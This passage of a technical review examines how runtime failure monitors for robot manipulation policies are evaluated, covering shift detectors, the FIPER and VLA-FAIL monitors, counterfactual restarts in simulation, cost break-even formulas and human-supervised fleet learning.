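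The true failure rate under the training conditions is unknown, so Farid and colleagues calculate an upper bound on it. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned policy can do on new cases than on its training cases. The upper bound is the average training loss plus a margin, which shrinks with more training environments and widens if training moves the policy far from its starting point. For a policy that learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, they report a bound of 10% with 99% confidence.

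The detector then watches n attempts under the new condition and declares a harmful shift if

observed failure rate − √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ) > bound

The square root allows for bad luck in the n attempts, and δ′ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small. Farid and colleagues accept a total error of 5%, of which the bound uses 1%, leaving 4% for δ′. With three attempts, the allowance is 0.73, so three failures give 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which exceeds 0.10. With ten attempts, the allowance is 0.40, so the result exceeds 0.10 only if at least six fail.

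If the new condition is no worse than training, the detector has at most a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a shift. This limit holds when the number of attempts is fixed in advance, but not when the test is repeated after every attempt. A second test in the opposite direction can classify a condition as harmless, and the detector outputs "unknown" when neither test is conclusive.

#### Mugs and bowls on a physical arm

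Farid and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policy on a Franka arm. They placed ten mugs within ranges of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres around the centre of the camera's view. Grasps failed more often as the range widened, but the detector declared a shift only at 0.5 metres, whereas in simulation it had also declared one at 0.4 metres. They then gave the arm ten bowls, and the detector declared a shift after three attempts, compared with four in simulation.

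The lack of alarms at shorter ranges is weak evidence that those positions were harmless. If a change raised the true failure rate from 10% to 40%, ten attempts would produce the required six failures only 17% of the time. Declaring the mug positions harmless with the same error rates would take at least 161 attempts without a failure, because the margin allowed for chance must be smaller than a lower bound that is itself no higher than 10%.

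Farid and colleagues also tested a drone in wind and clutter. In the simulated tests, two standard novelty detectors reacted to changes that made no difference to the drone's performance, while the group's own detector did not.

The method needs to know how each attempt ended, so it can judge a condition only after several failures and can't stop an attempt in progress. Evaluators testing runtime monitors can still use it to check whether a staged change harms the policy before they call it harmful.

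### An alarm only when two signals agree

A runtime monitor has to judge a single rollout before it ends. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also uncertain. This rule assumes that harmless novelty makes the observations unfamiliar without making the plans uncertain.

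It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation:

1. Take the features that the policy's own image encoder computes from the camera images.
2. Pass them through a network with random weights that never change. Its outputs have no meaning, but the same input always gives the same output.
3. Train another network to copy those outputs, using only features from successful familiar rollouts.
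4. At runtime, measure the distance between the two networks' outputs.

The copying network was trained only on familiar features, so its errors usually grow on unfamiliar ones. Using the policy's encoder also helps filter out visual details that the policy ignores.

For uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans and calculates their action-chunk entropy. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and finds the share p of plans that would put the gripper in each cell at a given future moment. The entropy at that moment is

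−Σ p log₂ p

and FIPER adds up the entropies for all the moments in the plan. If half the plans go left round an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit, because the policy is choosing between two clear options. If the plans spread evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, it is 4 bits. Variance could rank these two cases the other way round, because the left and right routes are far apart.

FIPER sums each signal over a window of recent steps, so a single odd image or scattered batch of plans rarely sets off an alarm.

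#### Where the novel successes came from

In simulation, Römer and colleagues changed the sizes of blocks, the positions of targets and the shape of a T-shaped object that the robot had to push. Success rates fell from 89% to 57% in one task, from 60% to 36% in another and from 40% to 29% in the third. Because the policies sometimes succeeded after the changes and sometimes failed without them, the simulated test had about 430 novel successes and 180 familiar failures, enough to cover all four combinations of familiar or novel conditions and success or failure.

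On hardware, Römer and colleagues had a Franka arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape after they moved the rope's starting position or twisted it about its own axis. Twisting changes how the rope bends, but this isn't visible in the first image and shows only when the robot lays down one end and that end springs back. Ten of the 20 rollouts failed: six after vertical moves, two after horizontal moves and two after twists. Their other physical data were 20 of Agia and colleagues' chair recordings, with the chair in varied starting poses. Römer and colleagues report a 67% success rate for these, or about 13 successes and 7 failures, whereas Agia and colleagues' own test had ten of each.

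All 40 physical test rollouts were novel. A pure novelty detector would score only 50% on them, so the test does measure whether FIPER can tell harmless novelty from failure. But it can't show how often FIPER interrupts a success or misses a failure under familiar conditions. The conformal guarantee on false alarms covers only familiar successes, so it applies to none of these rollouts.

#### Results for each signal

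The next table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes flagged.

| Task | Setting | Unfamiliarity alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Simulation | 92% / 74% | 76% / 46% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 98% / 58% | 84% / 39% | 84% / 38% |
| Pushing a T | Simulation | 80% / 69% | 99% / 57% | 98% / 56% |
| Folding a pretzel | Physical | 77% / 33% | 100% / 36% | 100% / 30% |
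| Pushing a chair | Physical | 98% / 39% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 7% |

In simulation, combining entropy and unfamiliarity hardly improved on entropy alone, and both approaches averaged about 70% balanced accuracy. On hardware, the combination reached 90%, compared with 81% for entropy alone and 76% for unfamiliarity alone. Almost all of that gain came from the chair, where the false alarm rate fell from about 40% to 7%.

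Römer and colleagues used a different window length and type of threshold for each detector, so the table does not compare the rules on equal terms. With the same settings, an alarm that requires both signals can never catch more failures than either signal alone, yet on the pretzel the combination caught 100% and unfamiliarity alone only 77%. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best combination of accuracy and speed across all five tasks, using the same rollouts they report, which probably makes every detector look better than it would on new rollouts.

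The physical samples are also small. The two tasks produced about 17 failures in total, so a monitor that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 16%. On the pretzel task, a false alarm rate of 30% corresponds to three false alarms in ten successful runs, with an exact 95% interval from 7% to 65%. On the chair task, Xu and colleagues' logpZO score, which uses only observations, had a balanced accuracy of 92%, compared with 96% for FIPER. Both methods caught every chair failure, and there were about 13 successful runs, so the gap amounts to roughly one false alarm.

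Römer and colleagues trained the unfamiliarity score on the same ten successful rollouts that they used to set its threshold. A network usually copies more accurately on its training examples, so the threshold may have been too low for new successes. Using separate rollouts for training and calibration might therefore reduce the false alarms, as they suggest.

### An alarm when either signal is high

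*VLA-FAIL* also uses both unfamiliarity and the policy's plans, but it raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold. Its designers reason that some policies fail smoothly in unfamiliar states, while others behave erratically without any obvious visual anomaly.

The unfamiliarity signal is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the VLA's last-layer features are from their average in the training data, relative to how much they normally vary. A feature that is 5 away from its average adds 25 to the squared distance if it normally varies by 1, but only 0.25 if it normally varies by 10. The full calculation also accounts for features that vary together. VLAs of this kind build each plan from random noise, which would affect the features, so the detector always starts from the same noise sample. It calculates a distance for each position in the plan and keeps the largest.

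The other signal compares the overlapping parts of two successive plans and divides their disagreement by the range of the planned movement. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.05 during a 20-centimetre movement but as 0.5 during a 2-centimetre one. The detector then smooths the result by adding 10% of each new value to 90% of the running score. A single disagreement has little effect, but ten equal ones in a row raise the score from zero to 65% of their value.

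Neither signal requires extra plans. The VLA π0.5 needed 77 milliseconds for each plan, and the combined monitor added 1 millisecond. Another VLA, X-VLA, needed 136 milliseconds, and the monitor added 3. The rival detectors were too slow to run live, so the researchers tested them in replay.

#### Six physical tasks

Each VLA performed six tasks on a physical arm, including stacking blocks, nesting cups and moving a toy carrot between pans. The researchers planned about 50 familiar and 30 novel rollouts per task, but the actual totals ranged from 62 to 235. They created the novel conditions with distractors, different colours, extra objects and starting positions outside the training range. The robot could still complete the task in every novel setup, so a robot that stood still was always failing.

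The policies failed in most of the novel setups. The published results don't separate familiar from novel rollouts or count the novel successes, so the test may consist mostly of successes in familiar setups and failures in novel ones. A monitor that detects only novelty would pass such a test.

The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over tasks. The right-hand column gives the share of rollouts that failed, which is also the score random guessing would get. LIBERO-Plus is a version of the LIBERO simulator with altered scenes, and STAC is Agia and colleagues' plan-disagreement score.

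| VLA | Setting | Plan inconsistency | Feature distance | Either | STAC | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Physical | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| X-VLA | LIBERO-Plus | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| π0.5 | Physical | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The combined detector scored about the same in simulation and on the robot, but guessing scores higher on the physical tasks, so the detector did somewhat better relative to guessing in simulation. With X-VLA, STAC was the best detector in simulation, and anyone choosing a monitor from those results alone would have selected it, but it was the worst on the robot. With π0.5, STAC did better on the robot than in simulation.

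Plan inconsistency alone scored at least as well on average as its combination with feature distance. The reasons to add feature distance are better scores on particular tasks, such as X-VLA's drawer task (0.91 for the combination against 0.83), and earlier alarms. The published 95% intervals don't help with such comparisons, because they cover only three random seeds on the same rollouts. Plan inconsistency has no interval because it involves no randomness.

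#### A metric for accuracy and speed together

*VLA-FAIL* introduces the area under the penalised detection time curve, a metric designed to reward early alarms without rewarding a monitor that always raises one. For each failed rollout, the detection time is the moment of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout's length, or 1 if the monitor misses the failure. If a monitor catches three failures at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and misses a fourth, its average detection time is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.55.

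The researchers repeat this at every useful threshold, plot the average against precision and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. Unlike many measures of warning time, this one doesn't require anyone to mark when the failure began.

The curve starts at the precision of a monitor that always raises an alarm, which equals the failure rate, and ends at 1. Its width therefore equals the policy's success rate, which is also the worst possible area. X-VLA succeeded in only 21% of rollouts when stacking T-shaped objects, so STAC's area of 0.21 on that task means it gave no useful warning. The same area would be excellent for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

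Dividing each area by the success rate makes tasks more comparable. The combined detector then averages 0.41 on the physical tasks and 0.28 in simulation for X-VLA, and 0.53 and 0.57 for π0.5, where lower is better. Its warnings were therefore worse on hardware for X-VLA and about the same for π0.5, although the tasks also differed.

#### Results with a fixed threshold

A robot's operator has to use one threshold. The next table shows average results when the researchers calibrated each signal for a 5% false alarm rate.

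| Detector | X-VLA, failures caught | X-VLA, false alarms | π0.5, failures caught | π0.5, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan inconsistency, physical | 77% | 6% | 55% | 9% |
| Feature distance, physical | 71% | 7% | 28% | 3% |
| Either, physical | 88% | 8% | 68% | 12% |
| Either, LIBERO-Plus | 90% | 9% | 87% | 10% |

The physical figures for π0.5 exclude the cup task because its published results are identical to X-VLA's, presumably through a copying error. The simulated rows for the separate signals are also omitted, because the published table sometimes shows feature distance catching more failures than the combined detector. That is impossible under the "either" rule with the same thresholds, so at least one column is probably mislabelled.

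For X-VLA, the combined detector worked almost equally well in simulation and on the robot. For π0.5, it caught 19 percentage points fewer failures on the robot. Calibration could explain much of that loss. The researchers calibrated with 100 successful rollouts per group of tasks in simulation but only 20 per physical task, and with 20 a single outlier sets the threshold. With π0.5 in the toy kitchen, feature distance caught 1% of failures.

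Some false alarm rates are also based on very few rollouts. X-VLA stacked the T-shaped objects in about 22 of 104 attempts, and 20 of those successes were used for calibration. The reported false alarm rate of zero therefore comes from two successful rollouts.

### What "both" and "either" cost

Suppose two signals each catch 80% of failures and flag 10% of successes, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm only when both signals fire would catch 64% of failures and flag 1% of successes, while raising one when either fires would catch 96% and flag 19%. Real signals often rise together, so the two rules usually differ by less.

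Römer and colleagues tried both rules with FIPER's two signals. The results are averages over their three simulated and two physical tasks.

| Type of threshold | Both, failures caught | Both, false alarms | Either, failures caught | Either, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Time-varying with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Time-varying without guarantee | 92% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

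The choice of rule also affects the false-alarm rate that calibration can guarantee. If each signal has a 5% chance of flagging a familiar success, an alarm that requires both signals has at most a 5% chance of doing so, while an alarm that either signal can trigger has up to a 10% chance. FIPER's main results use the most sensitive of its three thresholds, which has no guarantee.

*VLA-FAIL* had far fewer false alarms with the "either" rule than FIPER did. The two monitors differ in both their signals and their calibration sets. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER only on familiar successes. *VLA-FAIL* drew its 20 calibration rollouts at random from all successful ones, which could include some in novel setups. Its threshold may therefore have allowed for the same kinds of harmless novelty that appeared in the test. An operator would not have such rollouts for an unexpected change.

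The choice of rule depends on whether missed failures or false alarms matter more. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen smoothly puts the wrong object in a bowl. Its plans are certain and consistent, so FIPER's rule raises no alarm, but the "either" rule can catch the mistake because the features are unfamiliar. Those same features can cause a false alarm under the "either" rule if the robot picks up the right object. In a warehouse where someone must check every alarm, requiring both signals may be worth the extra misses. For a robot assisting a surgeon, catching more failures may be worth the extra false alarms. Neither rule helps if a robot ignores its instruction in a familiar scene and moves confidently, because neither signal rises.

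### Predicting the shift and the failure separately

A monitor can also report novelty and risk separately. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) does this for OpenVLA. Before the robot moves, a classifier labels the input familiar or unfamiliar based on the first image and the instruction. If the input is unfamiliar, another classifier assigns it to one of seven types of shift, such as camera position, lighting or wording. A separate model then estimates the risk of failure at every step from the type of shift, the movements so far and the VLA's internal features.

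Zhu and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, on ten LIBERO tasks. They held out one task at a time and trained on the other nine. Of the 1,400 shifted rollouts, 751 succeeded and 649 failed, so novelty was harmless slightly more often than not. Every type of shift produced both successes and failures, with failure rates ranging from 27.5% for changes of layout to 77.5% for changes of camera position.

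| Information used after 60 steps | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Type of shift | 0.674 |
| Movements | 0.776 |
| Movements and type of shift | 0.791 |
| Movements, type of shift and internal features | 0.850 |

In the top row, recognising the type of change was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.674, with no information about how the rollout was going. If all the novel successes in a physical test come from lighting changes and all the novel failures from moved tables, a monitor could separate them perfectly just by detecting that the table had moved.

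The false alarm rate depended heavily on how Zhu and colleagues counted false alarms. At step 60, the risk estimate was above its threshold in 12.5% of the runs that eventually succeeded, but by then it had crossed the threshold at least once in 51% of them. A monitor that stopped the robot at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of the runs in which the novelty was harmless.

The system also does not report risk whenever it classifies the first input as familiar. This excluded 216 of the shifted rollouts, 45 of which failed. It would also exclude most ordinary failures, which Mahato and Ren found to be common for OpenVLA. Zhu and colleagues measured risk only on shifted rollouts, so their results, like FIPER's physical results, leave the top row of the novelty table empty.

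### The rollouts a physical test needs

A physical test can support the claim that a monitor tolerates harmless novelty only if the same staged changes produce both successes and failures. If the monitor flags both at similar rates, it is detecting only the change. FIPER's pretzel test was just large enough to show a difference. The monitor raised alarms on all ten failures and three of the ten successes. If the true alarm rates were equal, a gap at least that large would have a 0.3% chance under an exact test, although choosing the settings on the same rollouts weakens that evidence. With alarms on eight failures and four successes, the chance would have been 17%.

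Showing that the false alarm rate is low takes more rollouts. If the monitor raises no alarms on 29 novel successes, its false alarm rate on such rollouts is below 10% with 95% confidence. If it raises one, the same bound requires 46 novel successes. The same numbers apply to the miss rate on novel failures.

The evaluation also needs familiar rollouts. Calibrating a 5% threshold takes at least 19 familiar successes, which the evaluator should collect before testing, without mixing in novel ones. A separate set of familiar successes measures the ordinary false alarm rate, and familiar failures show whether the monitor can detect a failure when nothing in the scene has changed.

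A reasonable minimum for one policy and task, if the policy succeeds in 90% of familiar rollouts and 50% of novel ones, would be:

| Kind of rollout | Expected number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 19 | Set the threshold |
| Familiar success | 71 | Measure ordinary false alarms |
| Familiar failure | 10 | Check detection without novelty |
| Novel success | 30 | Measure false alarms on harmless novelty |
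| Novel failure | 30 | Measure misses under novelty |

This takes 160 rollouts, or about eight hours at three minutes each. Collecting the ten familiar failures takes most of that time, and ten failures give only a rough detection rate. The 60 novel rollouts should cover several kinds of change, with both successes and failures for each kind if possible. Thirty successes under one coloured lamp would show that the monitor tolerates that lamp, but would give little evidence about how it handles a moved camera or a new cup.

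## Monitors tested live, with the power to stop the robot or call a person

In most published tests, live or replayed, the monitor's alarms triggered no response. Even a test with all four kinds of rollout may not show whether a monitor is useful if it leaves out the response, which can itself fail or do harm.

### What a replayed alarm leaves out

Computing delay is the easiest omission to fix, because evaluators can time a monitor without letting it control anything. *ReAP* gives times for monitors of the policy π0.5, which needs 67 milliseconds per plan on the GPU used. ReAP's image-based detector takes 10 milliseconds and doesn't need the policy's output. ReAP's second part, which predicts where a planned movement will lead, adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. FIPER, which samples many plans, raises the total to 225 milliseconds, about the same as STAC.

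The effect of a delay depends on how engineers connect the monitor. If the robot waits for the monitor before each movement, it stops and starts, and a hanging cloth may swing during the pauses. If the monitor runs in parallel, the policy behaves normally, but the monitor's alarms are based on a scene that has already changed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that monitors based on vision-language models run about one check per second, which limits their use against fast collisions. At that rate, a gripper moving at 30 centimetres per second travels 30 centimetres between checks.

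Replay also can't show whether the robot would have stopped in time, or whether stopping would have helped. For example, a robot that stops while holding a cup half off a shelf may still drop it.

The hardest thing to measure is the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. If an alarm stops the robot at 10 seconds, nobody sees whether the policy would have recovered at 12. A replay shows only how the rollout ended without a response. Judging whether an alarm helped requires both outcomes from the same moment, and a physical robot can produce only one.

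### Running the same moment twice in a simulator

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, obtain both outcomes by saving the full state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They restart from each saved moment many times, sometimes letting the policy continue and sometimes running a fixed recovery script first. In the script, the robot freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if it was closing it, pulls back and returns control to the policy. The study covers 1,562 LIBERO rollouts and 128,340 restarts, using π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

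OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in altered scenes. Only 14 of those rollouts had a saved moment from which simply continuing would have succeeded at least half the time. The recovery script would have met that standard in 33, but typically only if the alarm came by step 64 of 220. In 32 of the failures, neither response met the standard from any saved moment, so even an immediate alarm would probably not have saved the attempt.

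The same script did not help in every test. It made 25 of π0.5's 55 failures recoverable, the same number as letting the robot continue. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. A monitor's value therefore depends on the fallback it triggers, which detection scores don't measure.

#### When stopping costs more than it saves

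Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ask when it pays to stop the robot, reset the scene and try again. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have wasted, and a false one costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at a false alarm rate of

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T − t) / (Δ + C)

Here p is the share of rollouts that fail, d is the detection rate, T is the length of a failed rollout, t is the average time of the alarm in failed rollouts, and c is the cost of one step. Δ is the cost of a reset minus the time an interrupted rollout would still have needed to succeed, and C is the average cost of completing the task without a monitor. All costs are in units of one reset.

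One simple monitor raises an alarm when the gripper has stayed in almost the same place for too long. With OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, p was 13.7%, d was 88% and the average alarm came at step 133 of 220. Each caught failure saved time equal to about 0.09 resets. With Δ at 0.94 and C at 0.30, the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.0%. The researchers had set the threshold for 5% false alarms, but the rate on new rollouts was 7.25%, so the monitor's false alarms lost more than its correct alarms saved. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

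In 15 comparisons, no real monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Standard measures of accuracy and timing were favourable to the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts on the same data. A *SAFE*-style classifier did have a lower cost than no monitor in three of six tests with weakened policies, which failed more often and so gave it more chances to reduce the cost.

These results depend on the costs the researchers assigned. They set the cost of a reset equal to that of ten typical successful attempts, and every failure was a timeout that damaged nothing. If each failure also caused damage costing as much as one reset, and each correct alarm prevented that damage, the formula would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using. Evaluators can do this calculation from ordinary logs if they know how the rollouts with alarms would have ended without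 intervention.

### Estimating the missing outcome on hardware

Nobody can restore a physical scene exactly, so hardware tests have to compare groups of rollouts.

In the simplest design, silent monitoring, the monitor runs live and the software records its alarms, but the robot carries on. *ReAP* used this design with a physical robot, and balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The average of 80% matched the average over four simulated settings, though the simulated tasks were different. The researchers scored the rival monitors afterwards on the same recordings. Silent monitoring shows which alarms were false, and its results include the monitor's real delay. It doesn't test the response to an alarm, and it suits only tasks where people can accept the failures.

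Randomly suppressing alarms tests the response as well as the alarm. At the first alarm in each rollout, the software decides at random whether to act or let the robot continue. Suppose 15 of 20 rollouts succeed when it acts, and 8 of 20 succeed when it doesn't. Acting on an alarm appears to raise success from 40% to 75%, and the 8 successes without intervention suggest that about 40% of alarms were false. With so few alarms, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time.

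Randomly suppressing alarms takes fewer rollouts than switching the whole monitor on and off, because rollouts without an alarm are the same in both groups. If one rollout in five triggers an alarm, a 35-point gain in success on those rollouts raises overall success by 7 points, for example from 80% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 870 rollouts if they switched the monitor on for half of them, but only about 270 if they randomly suppressed alarms. Random suppression is suitable only where failure is harmless, such as when a robot moves soft toys on a padded table.

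Random suppression can't reveal harm from the monitor's own delay, because the monitor runs in both groups. To detect that harm, evaluators need rollouts with the monitor off. Running each starting arrangement once with the monitor and once without, in random order, improves the comparison. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) show that such matching is practical by using the same robot starting pose and object positions for every trial within a stage. Matched runs still aren't identical, so the comparison needs many pairs.

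### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Detection rates describe alarms, whereas an operator wants to know how many accidents the monitor prevents and how much work it interrupts. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Each rollout gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which the evaluator defines for the task. Then, averaging over rollouts:

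- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with a perfect system − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

In an invented example, a robot carries cups to a shelf. S is −1 if a cup breaks and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the cup arrives and 0 otherwise. Without a monitor, the robot breaks 20 cups in 100 rollouts and delivers 80. The monitor would raise an alarm in 16 of the 20 failures, but 4 of those alarms would come too late to save the cup. It would also stop the robot in 8 of the 80 good deliveries, and in one of them the sudden stop would make the cup slip.

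| Outcome of 100 rollouts | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Cup delivered | 80 | 72 |
| Cup broken | 20 | 9 |
| Robot stopped, cup intact | 0 | 19 |

The safety gain is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, the residual hazard is 0.09 and the availability cost is 0.08. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% but prevents only 55% of the breakages. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.20.

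All three are averages, so they can be estimated from two comparable groups of rollouts, one with the monitor on and one with it off, without knowing what would have happened in any particular rollout. If a perfect system would break no cups, the residual hazard can be estimated from the monitor-on group alone.

In a driving example run entirely in the CARLA simulator, Guerin and colleagues show how far alarm counts can mislead. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars in 53 runs, most of them with corrupted camera images. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if a detected object appears implausibly. It removed about three quarters of the hazard when measured by errors in the pedestrian detector, with an availability cost of 0.065, but it prevented only half of the accidents, with an availability cost of 0.80.

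Much of that loss comes from a rule that a stopped car stays stopped for the rest of the run, though a real car could drive on after a false alarm. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which would make the monitor look better than it would on a road.

### Calling a person for help

Most live physical tests use a person as the fallback. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that simulates 200 possible continuations, each ten steps long, in the policy's internal feature space. It requests supervision if these continuations look unfamiliar or if a classifier predicts failure in enough of them. The person then watches and takes over if necessary, and the researchers retrain the policy and the monitor on the results before the next round.

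The tests covered two simulated tasks and two physical ones, in which a Franka arm packed coffee pods and assembled gears. The table gives the share of physical attempts that succeeded with human help. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system, requests help when several copies of the policy disagree or when it estimates a high risk of failure.

| Physical task | System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
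| Coffee pods | Liu and colleagues | Constant supervision | 83.5% | 92.5% |
| Coffee pods | ThriftyDAgger | 23.1% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gears | Liu and colleagues | Constant supervision | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Gears | ThriftyDAgger | 44.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

In the last round, the new system averaged 88% on the physical tasks and 99% on the simulated tasks, nut assembly and threading. The physical figure may be lower because the tasks were harder, the policies were weaker or the monitoring was worse.

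#### Separating the monitor from the retraining

The lead over ThriftyDAgger can't be credited to the monitor alone. The two systems had similar numbers of interventions, but they retrained their policies on different human help. Liu and colleagues began with a round that a person watched throughout, which may have produced better corrections for later training. Only one experiment, run in simulation, held the policy fixed. It compared the full monitor with versions that used only the novelty check or only the failure classifier, and had no condition with the monitor off.

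In the same group's next study, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one policy for ten physical tasks and had five operators help it. After each round, they measured success both without the monitor and with the monitor and a helper. They ran 200 physical trials, 20 per task. Over three rounds, unaided success rose by 45% on the robot and 13% in simulation, while success with help stayed above 95% in both.

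Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of attempts alone and 95% with help. After retraining, it succeeds in 80% alone and 96% with help. Retraining has raised unaided success by 30 percentage points, and the gain from monitoring and help together has fallen from 45 points to 16. A study that reported only success with help would show a rise from 95% to 96% but would not show either of these changes.

The 16 points still reflect the combined effect of the monitor and the person. A skilled helper might rescue many rollouts even if the calls came at random times, so a fair test would include a comparison group with equally frequent random calls. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made a similar comparison in simulation, with resets instead of human help, and the monitors clearly beat random alarms in only 5 of 15 cases.

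Both studies by Liu's group also report a return on human effort, which is the success rate divided by 1 + H/T, where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of steps. The penalty for intervention is mild. If H counts every step under human control, a robot that always succeeds but is driven by a person from start to finish scores 0.5, the same as a robot that works alone and succeeds half the time.

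#### Interventions depend on who is watching

In both studies, the failure classifier learns from the moments just before a person took over. This avoids having to let the robot fail, but the labels then depend on how cautious the operator is. Suppose one operator would take over in 20 of 50 rollouts and another only in the worst ten of those. A monitor that flagged exactly the first operator's 20 would be perfect by that operator's labels but would have a false alarm rate of 25% by the second operator's, since it would flag 10 of the 40 rollouts in which the second operator would not take over.

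Liu and colleagues used one operator per task in the 2023 study, so it can't show how much this matters. They measured how closely the monitor matched the operator by dividing the number of steps both marked as risky by the number either marked. The score was 0.21 for the coffee pods and 0.26 for the gears, compared with 0.28 and 0.32 in simulation. If the monitor and the operator each marked 20 steps, a score of 0.21 would mean that about seven of those steps were the same. On every task, the monitor still matched the operator better than the three rival methods did.

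The fleet system also depends on the operator, because its novelty threshold loosens as people intervene less. That makes sense if they intervene less because the policy has improved, but interventions also fall if an operator becomes tired or inattentive. The monitor will then call for help less often when the human check is weakest.

#### Several robots and one queue

Yu and colleagues designed their system so that a few people could look after many robots. Its monitor, FLOAT, compares the policy's features so far with each training demonstration. It finds the way of matching the two sequences that gives the smallest total difference, a calculation known as optimal transport, and uses that difference for the closest demonstration as the score. FLOAT runs in parallel with the policy to avoid delaying it. An alarm puts the robot in a queue for the next free operator. The arm can return to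 a pose from before the trouble began while the operator restores the scene, for example by putting spilled marbles back in a cup.

The physical tasks were pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. In each stage, the researchers used 30 rollouts to set the threshold, then kept it fixed for 30 test rollouts. FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95%, more than 20% above STAC's. Over several rounds, the researchers report a more than fourfold increase in success and less than half the human intervention compared with earlier systems. Those gains also depended on retraining and on a person resetting the scene, which would not have been possible if the robot had broken the mug.

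When alarms queue for an operator, false ones can delay the response to real ones, and replay doesn't measure that delay. If ten robots each raise six alarms an hour and each alarm takes an operator one minute, a single operator is busy the whole time, and a robot in real trouble may have to wait. If half the alarms are false, removing them would free 30 minutes in every hour.

### Recovering without a person

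*RoboMonitor* reports a live physical test with automatic recovery. The monitor follows the stages of a task from camera images, and a separate program uses its output to start the next skill or a recovery routine. In the reel-packing trials, 13 of 15 attempted recoveries worked, compared with all 11 in the simulated toolbox task. The exact 95% intervals are 60% to 98% and 72% to 100%, so the recovery routines may have been equally reliable in both tasks. Counting the failures that the monitor missed, the robot recovered from 72% of its failures in the physical trials.

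The study reports no trials with recovery turned off. At most, the alarms rescued 13 of 40 trials, raising completion from 55% to 87.5%. The true gain is smaller if the robot would sometimes have tried again and succeeded without an alarm. Disabling only the recovery routines in a random half of the trials would measure this gain better than switching off the whole monitor, because the program also relies on the monitor to decide when each stage is finished.

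### What records from robots in routine use can show

Deployed robots produce far more rollouts than laboratory tests do, and under unstaged conditions. Companies that test self-driving cars publish disengagement reports, which list the times a person or a backup system took over from the driving software. Ferreira and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that conditions such as weather and light affect a car's perception. Such records can also show where takeovers cluster and how often operators have to respond.

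Live tests can't measure a monitor's detection rate unless someone also looks for failures that raised no alarm. A falling takeover rate could mean a better policy, easier routes, less cautious operators or a monitor that misses more failures. False alarms are also hard to count, because once the robot is stopped or a person takes over, no one can observe whether it would have failed.

An operator could estimate how many failures the monitor misses by checking a random sample of the rollouts without alarms. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 picks and the monitor raises 300 alarms, of which 240 are correct. Someone reviews 500 of the other 9,700 picks and finds five failures. That rate suggests 97 missed failures in total and a detection rate of 71%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 32 to 225 misses, so the detection rate could be between 52% and 88%. Reviewing 2,000 picks without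 alarms and finding 20 failures would give the same estimate but narrow the range to about 62% to 80%.
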